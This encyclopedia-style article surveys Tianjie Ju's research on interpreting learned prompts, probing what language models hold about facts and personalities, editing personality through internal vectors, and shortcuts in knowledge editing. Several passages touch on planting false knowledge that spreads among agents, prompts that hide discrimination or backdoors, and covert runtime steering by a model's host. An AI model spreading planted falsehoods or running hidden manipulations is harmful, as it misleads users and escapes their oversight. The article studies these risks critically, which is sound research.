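# Tianjie Ju's research on false knowledge in language models and groups of AI agents

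## Tianjie Ju's research career and the first study, on learned prompts

Tianjie Ju (鞠天杰) is a doctoral student in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, best known for showing that a false fact planted in one AI agent can spread to others through ordinary group conversation. The finding comes from *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, which Ju and nine co-authors posted in July 2024.

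Ju studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at Xidian University from 2017 to 2021, then began a doctorate that year under Gongshen Liu and Zhuosheng Zhang. From October 2024 to October 2025, Ju was a visiting student at the National University of Singapore under Mong-Li Lee and Wynne Hsu. Ju lists large language models, multi-agent systems for social simulation, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) as research interests. Ju's publication list on dblp, a computer science bibliography, starts with a 2021 paper on classifying encrypted network traffic, and most of the papers since 2023 are about language models.

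Ju's homepage still listed the doctorate as ongoing in March 2026, and there is no sign that this has since changed. Ju does not seem to have made public statements about AI safety outside the papers. The closest is an undated two-sentence biography, *Tianjie Ju*, on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. It mentions only an interest in interpretability, "especially probing tasks". Ju's views on safety therefore have to be inferred from the papers, which are joint work.

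### Tokens, layers and two sources of knowledge

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it at the model's input. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the vector at every position using information from other positions. The vector a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden representation at that layer. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for each token that might come next or fill a gap.

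Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern these computations. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task.

Parametric knowledge is information a model can produce from its trained weights alone, such as the capital of France. Context knowledge is information the model receives in its prompt or conversation, such as an article pasted above a question. An agent is a language model inside a program that gives it a role, keeps a record of earlier messages and passes its output to people, tools or other agents. When agents exchange messages, one agent's output becomes context knowledge for the next.

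### Prompts that match no words

People normally steer a model with a prompt written in words. A continuous prompt, or soft prompt, uses trained vectors in place of those words' embeddings. The developer freezes the model's weights, places a few of these vectors beside the input, and adjusts only the vectors until the model answers a set of training examples well. This takes far less computation than retraining the model, but the finished vectors don't match any entries in the model's vocabulary, so nobody can read them as instructions.

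Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that replacing each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest does not solve this problem. They trained prompts for five classification tasks while pulling the vectors towards the words of an unrelated text, and repeated this with 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, the nearest words had at least 94% overlap with the chosen text, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. For one prompt that classified news stories correctly 89% of the time, the nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

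They explained that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and that a deep network can respond quite differently to each of them. They also described a possible abuse, in which a company sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers its harmless nearest-word reading, while concealing that the prompt discriminates against a minority.

### A weighted mix of words

In *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023) accepted that no single word can represent a trained vector and proposed using a mix of many words instead. For one vector trained on film reviews, the mix included "quality", slightly less "drama" and "dark", and still less "taste".

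Let p be the trained vector, with d numbers in it, and let E be the table of embeddings, with one row for each of v words. The paper's Combination Hypothesis is that a list of weights r always exists such that

dist(rᵀE, pᵀ) ≤ Δ

Here rᵀE is the weighted sum of the embeddings, dist is straight-line distance, and Δ is the distance from p to the nearest single word's embedding. The proof has two cases. If the embeddings span the space, some weighted sum of them equals p exactly. If they do not, the projection of p onto the part they do span is a weighted sum of them, and it is at least as close to p as any single word's embedding.

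The proof is sound but establishes very little. A weight of one on the nearest word and zero on all the others gives a distance of exactly Δ, so the hypothesis holds for any vector, including random noise. The model in the study, BERT-base, has 30,522 embeddings of 768 numbers each, and Ju and colleagues note that the equation for an exact match then has infinitely many solutions in almost every case, so a great many different word lists would reproduce the same prompt. The existence of such a list therefore doesn't show what the prompt does, and the paper's interest lies in its method for choosing among them.

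It chooses r by minimising ℓ₁ + γℓ₂. The term ℓ₁, "prompt fidelity", is the distance between the mix and the trained vector. The term ℓ₂, "downstream fidelity", is the average over task texts x and words e of

a · D_KL(M(p⊕x), M(e⊕x))

where a is the weight of word e, M gives the model's output probabilities, ⊕ joins a prompt to a text, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Put simply, the method swaps the trained prompt for a single word, runs the frozen model, and penalises the word's weight according to how much the output changes. Words that by themselves make the model behave as the prompt does keep their weight. The setting γ = 0.09 fixes the balance between the two terms. Note that ℓ₂ scores words one at a time and never runs the mix itself.

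The method used in practice is also more restricted than the proof. It allows only positive weights, because negative ones would be confusing to interpret, and it uses only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data. Combinations with positive weights cover only part of the space, and a trained prompt may well lie outside that part.

### How well the mixes performed

Ju and colleagues trained three vectors per task on BERT-base. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and of Amazon product reviews, and to classify news reports by topic (AGNews). Most experiments used 100 training examples per class.

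They first trained mixes of words directly on the tasks, with no existing prompt to imitate. With 100 examples per class, the mixes came within two points of ordinary continuous prompts on three tasks and beat them by almost seven points on IMDB. On the full datasets, they trailed by about three to six points. These results come from a single run with one random seed. Chen, Li and He (2024) later repeated the comparison in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, using five seeds and the larger BERT-large on three of the four datasets. With one prompt vector and full data, the mixes matched ordinary continuous prompts to within half a point. Mixes of words can therefore work as continuous prompts. The next experiment bears on whether they also explain a prompt that someone has already trained.

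| Task | Accuracy, trained prompt (%) | Accuracy, nearest word (%) | Accuracy, mix (%) | Squared distance, nearest word | Squared distance, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.36 | 49.86 | 75.18 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| IMDB | 71.50 | 50.12 | 66.77 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Amazon | 78.08 | 50.06 | 69.72 | 0.0036 | 0.0032 |
| AGNews | 86.46 | 49.55 | 74.21 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |

The mixes recover much of the trained prompts' accuracy, while the nearest words recover almost none, even though the mixes are only about 4 to 11% closer to the trained vectors than the nearest words are. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and Khashabi and colleagues had found much the same. The case for the mixes has to rest on how well they reproduce the trained prompts' performance on downstream tasks.

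In one of two further checks on whether the words mean anything, Ju and colleagues ran the method on three handwritten three-word prompts, where the right answer was known. Six of the nine words received more than 20% of the weight. "Exactly" and "drama" received little, but their near-synonyms "completely" and "film" received a lot. "Cat" got 1.32%, and the method represented it as a jumble of other words, even though putting nearly all the weight on "cat" would have matched the vector almost perfectly. Ju and colleagues attribute this to "cat" not helping with judging films. This is a weakness in a tool for finding out what a prompt contains, because an auditor would especially want to see irrelevant or hidden content.

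In the other check, they kept only the five words with the largest weights for each vector and retrained the weights. On SST-2, with 100 examples per class, this gave 74.79% accuracy, compared with 57.11% for five random words and 53.98% for the five nearest words. The chosen words carry information about the task, but because the weights were retrained, the result does not show that the original prompt worked through those words.

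### Shortcuts, and moving prompts between models

The word lists for SST-2 contained odd words such as "taste" and "something". Ju and colleagues suspected shortcuts, or superficial cues that work on a benchmark but fail elsewhere. To test this, they added an irrelevant sentence of the opposite sentiment to the end of each review, such as "The food tastes delicious" after a negative one. Accuracy for the prompt trained on the full dataset fell from 86.91% to 2.53%. Similar sentences about cats and about "something dark" lowered it to 9.50% and 3.84%.

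The collapse is striking and certainly shows that the classifier is brittle, but it is weaker evidence for the word lists. The experiment had no control sentence that expressed the opposite sentiment without the suspect words, and the sentence about cats contained the answer words "great" and "terrible" themselves. A classifier that followed the last opinion in the text would fail in the same way, whatever the method had found.

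In the ethics statement, the authors write that continuous prompts may carry systematic bias or discrimination as well as shortcuts. The bias could be picked up from training data or planted on purpose as a backdoor, and they hope the method will help detect it. They did not test the method on a planted backdoor.

The mixes can also be used to move prompts between models. A continuous prompt trained for one model is normally useless in another, whose embeddings have a different length and arrangement. A list of word weights can be reused without further training by multiplying it by the second model's embeddings, as rᵀE_b. Ju and colleagues moved prompts from BERT-base to BERT-large and to two sizes of RoBERTa, a related model. Over four tasks and three target models, the transferred prompts beat nearest words, a handwritten template and an automatically generated template in 8 of 12 cases.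 The best result was 90.33%, on Amazon reviews with RoBERTa-large. On SST-2, the transferred prompts did worse than the automatic template on all three models, which Ju and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in the original prompt.

The handwritten baseline was also weak. Ju and colleagues used whichever template had done best on BERT-base, which is fair without labelled data for the new model. But in their appendix, a plain "News category:" template scores about 80% on both RoBERTa models, some 11 points above the transferred prompt.

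### Critics and successors

Khashabi and colleagues had anticipated the move from single words to mixtures. They pointed out that a set of weights over the vocabulary is another way of writing a point in the embedding space, so searching for readable prompts among such weights runs into waywardness again. Ju's paper partly answers this with ℓ₂, which ties each word to the model's behaviour as well as to its position. The answer would be stronger if Ju and colleagues had tried to build a wayward mixture, one that performs well but yields a misleading word list.

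Chen and colleagues objected that the lists were fragments mixed with stop words and had no coherent meaning. Ju and colleagues concede part of this. For news classification, the top words included "Free", "than" and "should", which they found hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues instead mixed whole descriptive sentences written by GPT-4o. The sentences are easier to read than the words, but training keeps adjusting their vectors, so a vector may drift away from the sentence that labels it.

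Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) raised a deeper objection in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. Reading a prompt vector by vector assumes that each vector has its own meaning, but the instruction may exist only in the combination. Ju's paper predates this objection and does not answer it. It does argue that adding vectors is "somehow equivalent" to placing them side by side, because a linear map applied to two joined vectors gives W₁x₁ + W₂x₂. But that expression applies a different matrix to each vector, whereas a mix of embeddings treats them all alike, so adding "not" and "good" loses their order. A language model's layers are also not linear.

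The alternative from Ramati and colleagues, InSPEcT, works on hidden representations. They run the model on the continuous prompt, copy the resulting hidden representations from one layer into placeholder positions in a second run, and let the model continue a list of task descriptions. From a sentiment prompt they obtained "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". They also tested for bias, using a comparison that Ju's shortcut experiment lacked. When the generated text contained words known to be misleading cues, the model's predictions tended to be biased in the expected direction, and when the text contained no such words, they showed no bias on average. Ju's method still has the advantage of producing a working replacement for the prompt, which InSPEcT does not. Ju's next study also examined the model's layers rather than its input, using probes, which are small classifiers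 trained on hidden representations.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, went further and trained a language model to translate continuous prompts into text. When its translations were used as prompts on unfamiliar tasks, they kept about 32% of the original prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. They do not cite Ju. Their translator can often name the task a prompt performs, but it does not show which features of the input the prompt relies on, which Ju and colleagues had hoped to learn from "taste" and "something".

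## What a model's layers hold: facts given in the prompt, and an assigned personality

To build a probe, researchers run a language model on many texts whose labels they know, save the vector that one layer computes for one token, and train a classifier to predict the label from that vector. They don't change the language model. If the classifier predicts the labels of new texts well, the vector contains information about the label.

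Ju has used probes in two studies. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify which fact a model had just been given in its prompt. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify which personality a prompt had assigned, then used them to change the model's answers.

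Both studies use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each label and pick the label with the highest total. A more powerful classifier might succeed by computing the answer itself, which would be poor evidence that the layer already held it.

### V-information

Accuracy is a coarse score for a probe, because two probes can both pick the right label every time while one is far more certain than the other. Ju and colleagues therefore use V-information, which measures how far a representation reduces a simple classifier's uncertainty about a label:

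I(R → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

R is the hidden representation and Y is the label. H(Y), the label entropy, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the best available probe gives the correct label when its input is blank (a vector of zeros). H(Y | R) is the same average when the probe receives R. V stands for the family of permitted classifiers, here linear classifiers.

Suppose the label is one of four equally likely passwords. With a blank input, the best a probe can do is give each password a probability of 1/4, so H(Y) is 2 bits. A perfect probe has no uncertainty left once it sees R, so the score cannot exceed 2. A score of 1.83 leaves 0.17 bits, which means that the probe typically gives the right password a probability of about 0.89. (The study also adds 0.01 before taking logarithms, to limit the effect of extreme errors, and this shifts the figures slightly.)

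A negative score means the probe does worse than guessing. By definition the score should never be negative, because the best probe could always ignore R. Negative scores occur in practice because researchers train a probe on some passages and score it on others. The password experiment below has 320 training passages, and the largest model's vectors have 8,192 numbers each, so a probe can easily learn patterns that appear in the training passages by chance.

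### True, false and invented facts

The context-knowledge study examined the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights in LLaMA 2, Meta's family of open models. Each size comes in a base version, which Meta trained only to continue text, and a chat version, which it trained further to follow instructions.

Ju and colleagues took 50 widely known facts from an existing question set and had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the truth and 100 supporting a falsehood for each one. For the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?", the true passages described a film director and the false ones a graphic designer who was good with Photoshop. The researchers then gave LLaMA 2 one passage and the question, and told it to answer only from the passage. They used the probe to predict which kind of passage the model had been given, based on the vector for a token in the question. Since the question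 never changed, any difference in the vector had to come from the passage.

A model may have already learned these facts in training, so the study also included the password of "the president's laptop", which no model could have learned. It used four random ten-character passwords, with 100 passages for each.

Before probing, Ju and colleagues checked that the passages changed the models' answers. This is how often each model still gave the true answer after reading a false passage:

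| Size | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.76 | 4.80 |
| 13B | 17.27 | 6.08 |
| 70B | 12.23 | 14.51 |

They concluded that chat models adopt knowledge from the context more reliably than base models, and they did most of their probing on chat models. With false passages, this holds at the two smaller sizes, but the 70B chat model kept the true answer slightly more often than the 70B base model. On the password question, the chat models scored 98.25% at every size, compared with 86 to 92% for the base models.

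Ju and colleagues take the check as evidence that the passages can change what a model treats as known. But a model that follows the instruction to answer only from the passage should give the false answer regardless of what it has stored. The check therefore doesn't show whether the model accepted the false claim or only followed the instruction, and this difference matters for Ju's later work on agents that encounter false evidence in conversation.

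*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence asserting a wrong answer. With no instruction about which source to trust, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence. Telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. These results support Ju's finding, since a bare false statement is enough to change most answers even in much stronger models, but the wording of the prompt can remove much of the effect.

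### Where the information appears

Ju and colleagues found that upper layers, those nearer the output, hold more context knowledge. Averaged over the 50 facts, the score for the question's last token rose with depth, most steeply in the early layers. The 7B and 13B models reached high scores sooner than the 70B model, whose score rose slowly and dropped a little in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more layers than it needs, or that its last layers remove shortcuts, but they tested neither idea.

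The rise is expected, because the model has to produce different answers for the two kinds of passage. It is also unclear what the probe detected in the passages for the 50 facts. Passages about a film director differ from passages about a graphic designer in nearly all their vocabulary, so a probe could score well by detecting the topic. The password passages are a better test because they differ mainly in a random string. The 13B model showed a broadly similar pattern on those passages, with lower scores in the middle layers.

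Later work on other models tends to put the peak in somewhat earlier layers. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports that in two 7B image-and-text reasoning models, probes for conflicting knowledge worked best in layers 15 to 22 and then declined. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for routing questions in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system feeds stored texts to a model as it answers, also mostly worked best in the middle layers. The labels differ from Ju's, so neither result contradicts the 2024 study. But they suggest that the "upper layers" finding is specific to LLaMA 2 on this task, and it fits the 70B model only loosely.

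The second finding is about which tokens carry the information. In the lower layers, tokens that name the subject or relation, such as "London" and "capital", scored higher than the other tokens in the question. In higher layers, the other tokens, including "Answer" and the colon after it, caught up and then scored higher. Ju and colleagues attribute this change to self-attention, which a layer uses to bring information from other positions into a token's vector.

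That is plausible, although tokens such as "Answer" also come just before the model's reply, so their position may explain part of their late advantage. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites earlier work showing that apparent differences between layers can be artefacts of position and training. Ju and colleagues tested one effect of position by putting zero to three line breaks between the passage and the question, and found that a probe could not detect how many there were. This rules out small shifts of the whole question as an explanation, but not the order of tokens within it.

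### Irrelevant text and the word "forget"

For the third finding, Ju and colleagues placed up to five irrelevant passages after the one containing the password and probed the last token of the question in the 70B chat model. The abstract describes the result as the model gradually forgetting earlier context knowledge in its intermediate layers. These are some of the scores, averaged over blocks of five layers, where 2 is the ceiling:

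| Irrelevant passages | Layers 25–29 | Layers 35–39 | Layers 45–49 | Layers 55–59 | Layers 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −0.53 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −0.44 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 0.43 |

At layers 35 to 39, a single irrelevant passage lowers the score from 1.08 to −0.11. Ten layers later the score has risen to 1.78, and the model still answers almost every question correctly. The model therefore had not lost the password at layer 35, since it could not otherwise have produced it at layer 45.

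It is more likely that, with more text in between, the question's last token picks up the password at a later layer. The passage with the password is still in the prompt, and its tokens have their own vectors, which the experiment did not probe. The last token can draw on those vectors at each layer. The scores also don't fall steadily as irrelevant passages are added, and most of the drop comes with the first one.

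Ju and colleagues propose that the irrelevant text interferes with the password because the model stores the two in overlapping directions, but they did not measure those directions. Probing the password's own tokens as well would show whether the information had faded there or had not yet reached the end of the question.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A high score shows that a weighted sum of a vector's numbers can recover the label, but not that the model uses this information. *When Models Know More Than They Say* repeats this warning from the researcher Yonatan Belinkov. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), also citing earlier studies, adds that high scores often come from superficial cues in the text.

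A low score is also weak evidence that a layer lacks the information, which may be at another token or in a form that no weighted sum can read. For example, with no irrelevant text, the 70B model's last five layers scored 0.95, which means that the probe typically gave the right password a probability of about 0.48, while the model itself answered correctly 98.25% of the time.

Researchers have to change something in a model and watch the output to find out whether the model relies on it. Such experiments give less regular results than Ju's curves. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports interventions on a 26-layer Gemma model, meant to make it favour its stored knowledge over the prompt. Intervening on a whole layer did not give a consistent gain across three types of conflict for any layer. What a layer does seems to depend on the input, so an average over 50 facts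 may hide much variation.

Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the patterns arise and that they tested only LLaMA 2. In their ethics statement, they warn that people could use the same procedure to have models write misleading evidence, and they call on authorities to scrutinise applications of language models more strictly. They also warn that models readily retain private information from a prompt, and that such text might later become training data. The password experiment supports only part of this second concern, because it shows that a model can repeat a secret that is still in its prompt. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that whether training would store the secret in the weights is a separate question.

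### Probing an assigned personality

The personality study used the same kind of probe and added an intervention. It tested neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), extraversion and agreeableness, which are three of the Big Five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The prompt told a model that it was an assistant "with the personality of" one of these traits and asked its opinion of a topic such as Murano, the Venetian island known for glassmaking. The probe had to identify the trait from the vector for the prompt's last token.

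Across 11 open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, the scores rose quickly from about layer 5 to layer 12 and then levelled off. In LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, they rose from 0.42 in the first four layers to 1.10 from layer 12 onwards. The scores are almost certainly in natural-log units, which would mean the probe was close to perfect, because they settle almost exactly at 1.0986, the natural logarithm of 3 and the maximum for three equally likely labels. The paper's formula, however, uses base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 1.585.

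Ju and colleagues report that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, raises most scores by 1 to 3% in the middle and upper layers. This is a small change because the scores were already close to the maximum. From layer 12 upwards, the LLaMA 3.1 base model's lowest score was 1.079, which means that the probe typically gave the right trait a probability of 0.98.

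A more basic problem is that the prompt names the trait. The probe only has to detect which of three words appeared in the instruction, and the model could retain that word without representing anything like a personality. A better test would describe people without naming the trait.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, came closer to this. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used its explanations as character descriptions in prompts. They fitted one direction for each of the Big Five traits from the resulting vectors. These directions also separated adjectives at opposite ends of a trait, best in the middle to late layers. Their result, on a larger model and with less help from the prompt, supports Ju's claim that linear probes can detect personality-related information.

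### Moving a response across the probe's boundary

A linear probe divides the space of possible vectors into regions, one for each trait. Ju and colleagues use these regions to edit the model's behaviour while it writes. For every new token they go through the layers from the bottom up. If the layer's probe already reads the vector as the target trait, they leave it alone. If not, they add

Δ = [(σ⁻¹(p̂) − b − wᵀR) / ‖w‖] × [w / ‖w‖]

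Here R is the vector, w and b are the probe's weights and bias for the target trait, p̂ is the probability the probe should give that trait after the shift, and σ⁻¹(p̂) = ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)). The first bracket is the distance to move, and the second is the direction that raises the target's score fastest. After the shift, the target's score wᵀR + b equals σ⁻¹(p̂).

For a probe with a single yes-or-no label, this is the shortest move that reaches the chosen probability. With three traits, the probe outputs the trait with the highest score, and the formula sets only one of the three scores, so another trait can still score higher.

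In the main test, the prompt asked for one trait while the edit aimed at another. A separate classifier judged whether each response showed the target trait, and GPT-4 rated how well the response fitted a list of adjectives for that trait, from 1 to 5, before and after the edit. These are the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Trait in prompt → target of edit | Success rate (%) | Change in GPT-4 rating |
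|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness → extraversion | 100.00 | 0.76 |
| Extraversion → neuroticism | 95.89 | 3.15 |
| Neuroticism → extraversion | 88.06 | 3.64 |
| Agreeableness → neuroticism | 78.08 | 3.15 |
| Extraversion → agreeableness | 35.00 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism → agreeableness | 3.33 | 1.35 |

The new method's average success rate was 66.73%, compared with 13.69% for MEND, which alters the model's weights, and 10.87% for IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt. The new method averaged about 44% on LLaMA 2 7B Chat and the LLaMA 3.1 base model. The test set had 200 topics, but the samples seem to have been small, since a rate of 3.33% is impossible with 200 responses and fits 2 out of 60.

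The success of an edit depends more on the target trait than on the distance between the two traits. On all three models, both edits towards agreeableness did worse than any of the other four. Ju and colleagues explain the uneven results by distance. In a two-dimensional plot of the middle layers, neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart with extraversion between them, so they expect edits between the outer two to be hardest. But distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why edits from agreeableness to neuroticism succeeded 78% of the time and the reverse only 3%.

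Part of this may come from the measurements. On LLaMA 2, MEND scored 96.97% for turning neuroticism into extraversion while the GPT-4 rating did not change, which suggests that the classifier labels a lot of text as extraverted. For neuroticism to agreeableness, the classifier found almost no successes, but the rating clearly rose. One answer edited this way calls Murano "peaceful and serene" but still opens with a nervous smile. GPT-4's adjectives for agreeableness also include both "honest" and "dishonest", which probably made the measurements less reliable.

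### Costs, a conflicting result and misuse

The edit did little harm to general ability on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.75% before editing and between 63.15% and 63.54% after it, while MEND and IKE lowered the score to about 59% and 60%. Zheng, Yang and colleagues write in *DPN-LE* that most existing methods of personality editing change many neurons and degrade performance significantly, so a loss of under two points compares well. Multiple-choice answers are short, however, and an edit that acts on every token could do more damage in long responses. Training the probes took only 0.1 hours, but the edit raised the time per response from 0.19 to 0.56 minutes.

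Frising and Balcells got a much weaker effect from their directions. Steering changed which statements about extraversion the model chose from a list, but had no observable effect once the prompt included a character description. They saw little change in open-ended answers. These findings conflict with Ju's central result, that an edit can override a personality stated in the prompt. A difference in method may explain the conflict. Frising and Balcells added a fixed amount at the last token of the input, whereas Ju and colleagues correct every generated token by as much as the probe requires. Nobody has yet tried Ju's stronger edit on a model as large as 70B, so it is uncertain how far the result extends beyond small models.

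The successful edit shows that these directions can influence what a model writes, which probing alone could not show. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them when it hasn't been edited. Removing the directions and checking whether the assigned personality disappears would test that more directly.

In the ethics statement, Ju and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to covertly manipulate a model as it runs, so that it produces "outputs contrary to explicit instructions". The risk comes from whoever hosts the model, since the method requires access to internal vectors that an ordinary user can't reach through a chat window. A customer could not detect the manipulation by reading the prompt or checking the weights, because the edit changes neither.

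## Why editing one fact leaves related answers unchanged

Unlike the personality edits, knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model states a different fact from then on. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (next Olympic Games, host country, Japan), and an edit replaces the object. Answers that depend on the fact should also change, but often they don't. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*.

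### How ROME replaces a fact

The study used three editing methods. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced one of them, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored one hidden representation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring middle-layer representations at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect, most of which came from the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately.

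ROME treats one weight matrix W in that network as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector that stands for a subject. Multiplying it by W gives a value, a vector that carries information about the subject. To make an edit, ROME computes the subject's key k\* by averaging over short texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict the new object, while keeping the way the model completes "[subject] is a" close to what it was. Finally, it replaces W with

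Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new value and the old one. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\* and changes the other stored values as little as possible.

MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and can insert many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted change to the model's weights.

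### A direct link from the first item to the last

"Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?" is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining two or more facts. A model could go from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Asia. But if its training text often mentioned the Games and Asia together, it may have learned to link the two directly, which Ju and colleagues call a factual shortcut. If an edit then changes the host country from Japan to France, the two-step route leads to Europe, but the shortcut still leads to Asia. Both routes gave the same answer before the edit, so nobody would have noticed the shortcut. This example is the paper's illustration, not a measured result.

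To look for real cases, they used 3,000 chains of two, three or four facts from *MQuAKE*, a benchmark that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built from the database Wikidata. Each chain comes with one or more edits and three wordings of the same multi-hop question. One question asks for the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, after an edit that makes Jack Dorsey a citizen of Latvia.

In more than two thirds of the chains, the first and last items appear together somewhere in Wikipedia, in some cases over 10,000 times. This is weak evidence of a shortcut. The most frequent pair the paper lists is "Rhode Island" and "English", with 42,754 joint appearances, but "English" is a common word that can appear for many reasons besides Rhode Island's language.

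### Comparing neurons

Ju and colleagues then looked inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using a method called Knowledge Neurons. A neuron here is a single number inside a feed-forward network. The method raises it from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up how strongly the steps affect the probability of the correct answer. Neurons that score above 0.2 count as crucial. The study's measure of overlap is

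O = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁|

where N₁ is the set of crucial neurons for the chain's single-fact questions and N₂ is the set for the multi-hop question. A model that reasons step by step should reuse the single-fact neurons, so a low overlap would suggest a shortcut.

With a few-shot prompt, which shows worked examples and then asks for the answer directly, the overlap was 2.89% for chains whose first and last items appeared together more than ten times and 3.41% for the rest. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out its reasoning first, the figures were 3.46% and 3.61%. The differences are in the predicted direction but tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error. When Ju and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, one comparison reversed, with the overlap for the rarer pairs slightly higher without written reasoning (3.09%) than with it (3.01%).

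The measure is also hard to interpret. N₁ is about ten times as large as N₂, so the overlap can't go much above 10% even if the model reuses every neuron. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model's written reasoning usually contains the answer before the model gives its final answer, so the crucial neurons may reflect copying instead of recall.

### What goes wrong after an edit

Next, Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B and asked all three versions of each multi-hop question. They sorted the failures into cases where the edit itself had not worked, cases where the model knew every single fact but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question (a "shortcut failure"), and cases where it gave some other wrong answer. These are percentages of cases, and a case counts as a success, a shortcut failure or another wrong answer if at least one of its three questions fits:

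| Model and editor | Success | Edit failed | Shortcut failure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 22.97 | 33.03 | 18.97 | 43.84 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 8.94 | 39.87 | 14.57 | 47.93 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.01 | 33.37 | 19.20 | 51.47 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 19.97 | 43.57 | 20.96 | 39.00 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 12.16 | 25.37 | 24.14 | 58.47 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 12.56 | 32.00 | 21.64 | 53.66 |

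Shortcut failures make up about 20% of all cases on average, although the abstract gives this figure as a share of failures. Models seldom got all three questions right, so the share is similar, about 15 to 25%, among cases with at least one wrong answer. In every row, other wrong answers were roughly two to three times as common as shortcut failures. The rows add up to more than 100% because one case can fall into several columns.

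The low success rates agree with earlier results. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-J could answer 40.5% of the chains before editing and 7.4% after a ROME edit, or 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 of the benchmark's 3,000 answers become wrong if researchers pool the edits from all the cases. This flaw probably did not affect Ju's 8.94% for ROME, because that figure is close to the 7.4% that Zhong and colleagues got by editing one case at a time.

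### Does an old answer mean a shortcut?

Ju and colleagues infer that the model took a shortcut because its answer didn't change. But a model could also give the old answer by working through both steps and using the outdated fact for the first. For example, it might answer "France" when asked for the host country but still use Japan to work out the continent.

They have some evidence for their interpretation. When all three questions got the old answer, the first and last items tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia. However, success was also more common among frequent pairs. With MEMIT on LLaMA-2, the success rate was 17.46% for pairs that appeared together more than ten times, compared with 12.56% overall. Frequent pairs may simply involve well-known things, which a model can answer questions about more easily by either route.

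In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut explanation more directly on LLaMA-3 8B. They selected questions that the model could answer even when the wording left out the first relation, which suggests a shortcut. They then edited the first fact with AlphaEdit, a later editor in the same family as ROME. In about 65% of these cases, the model gave the new answer to the multi-hop question. A shortcut therefore doesn't usually preserve the old answer, though it may explain some of the remaining cases. Yao and colleagues argue that edits confined to a few layers often fail to reach the parts of the model that perform the second step.

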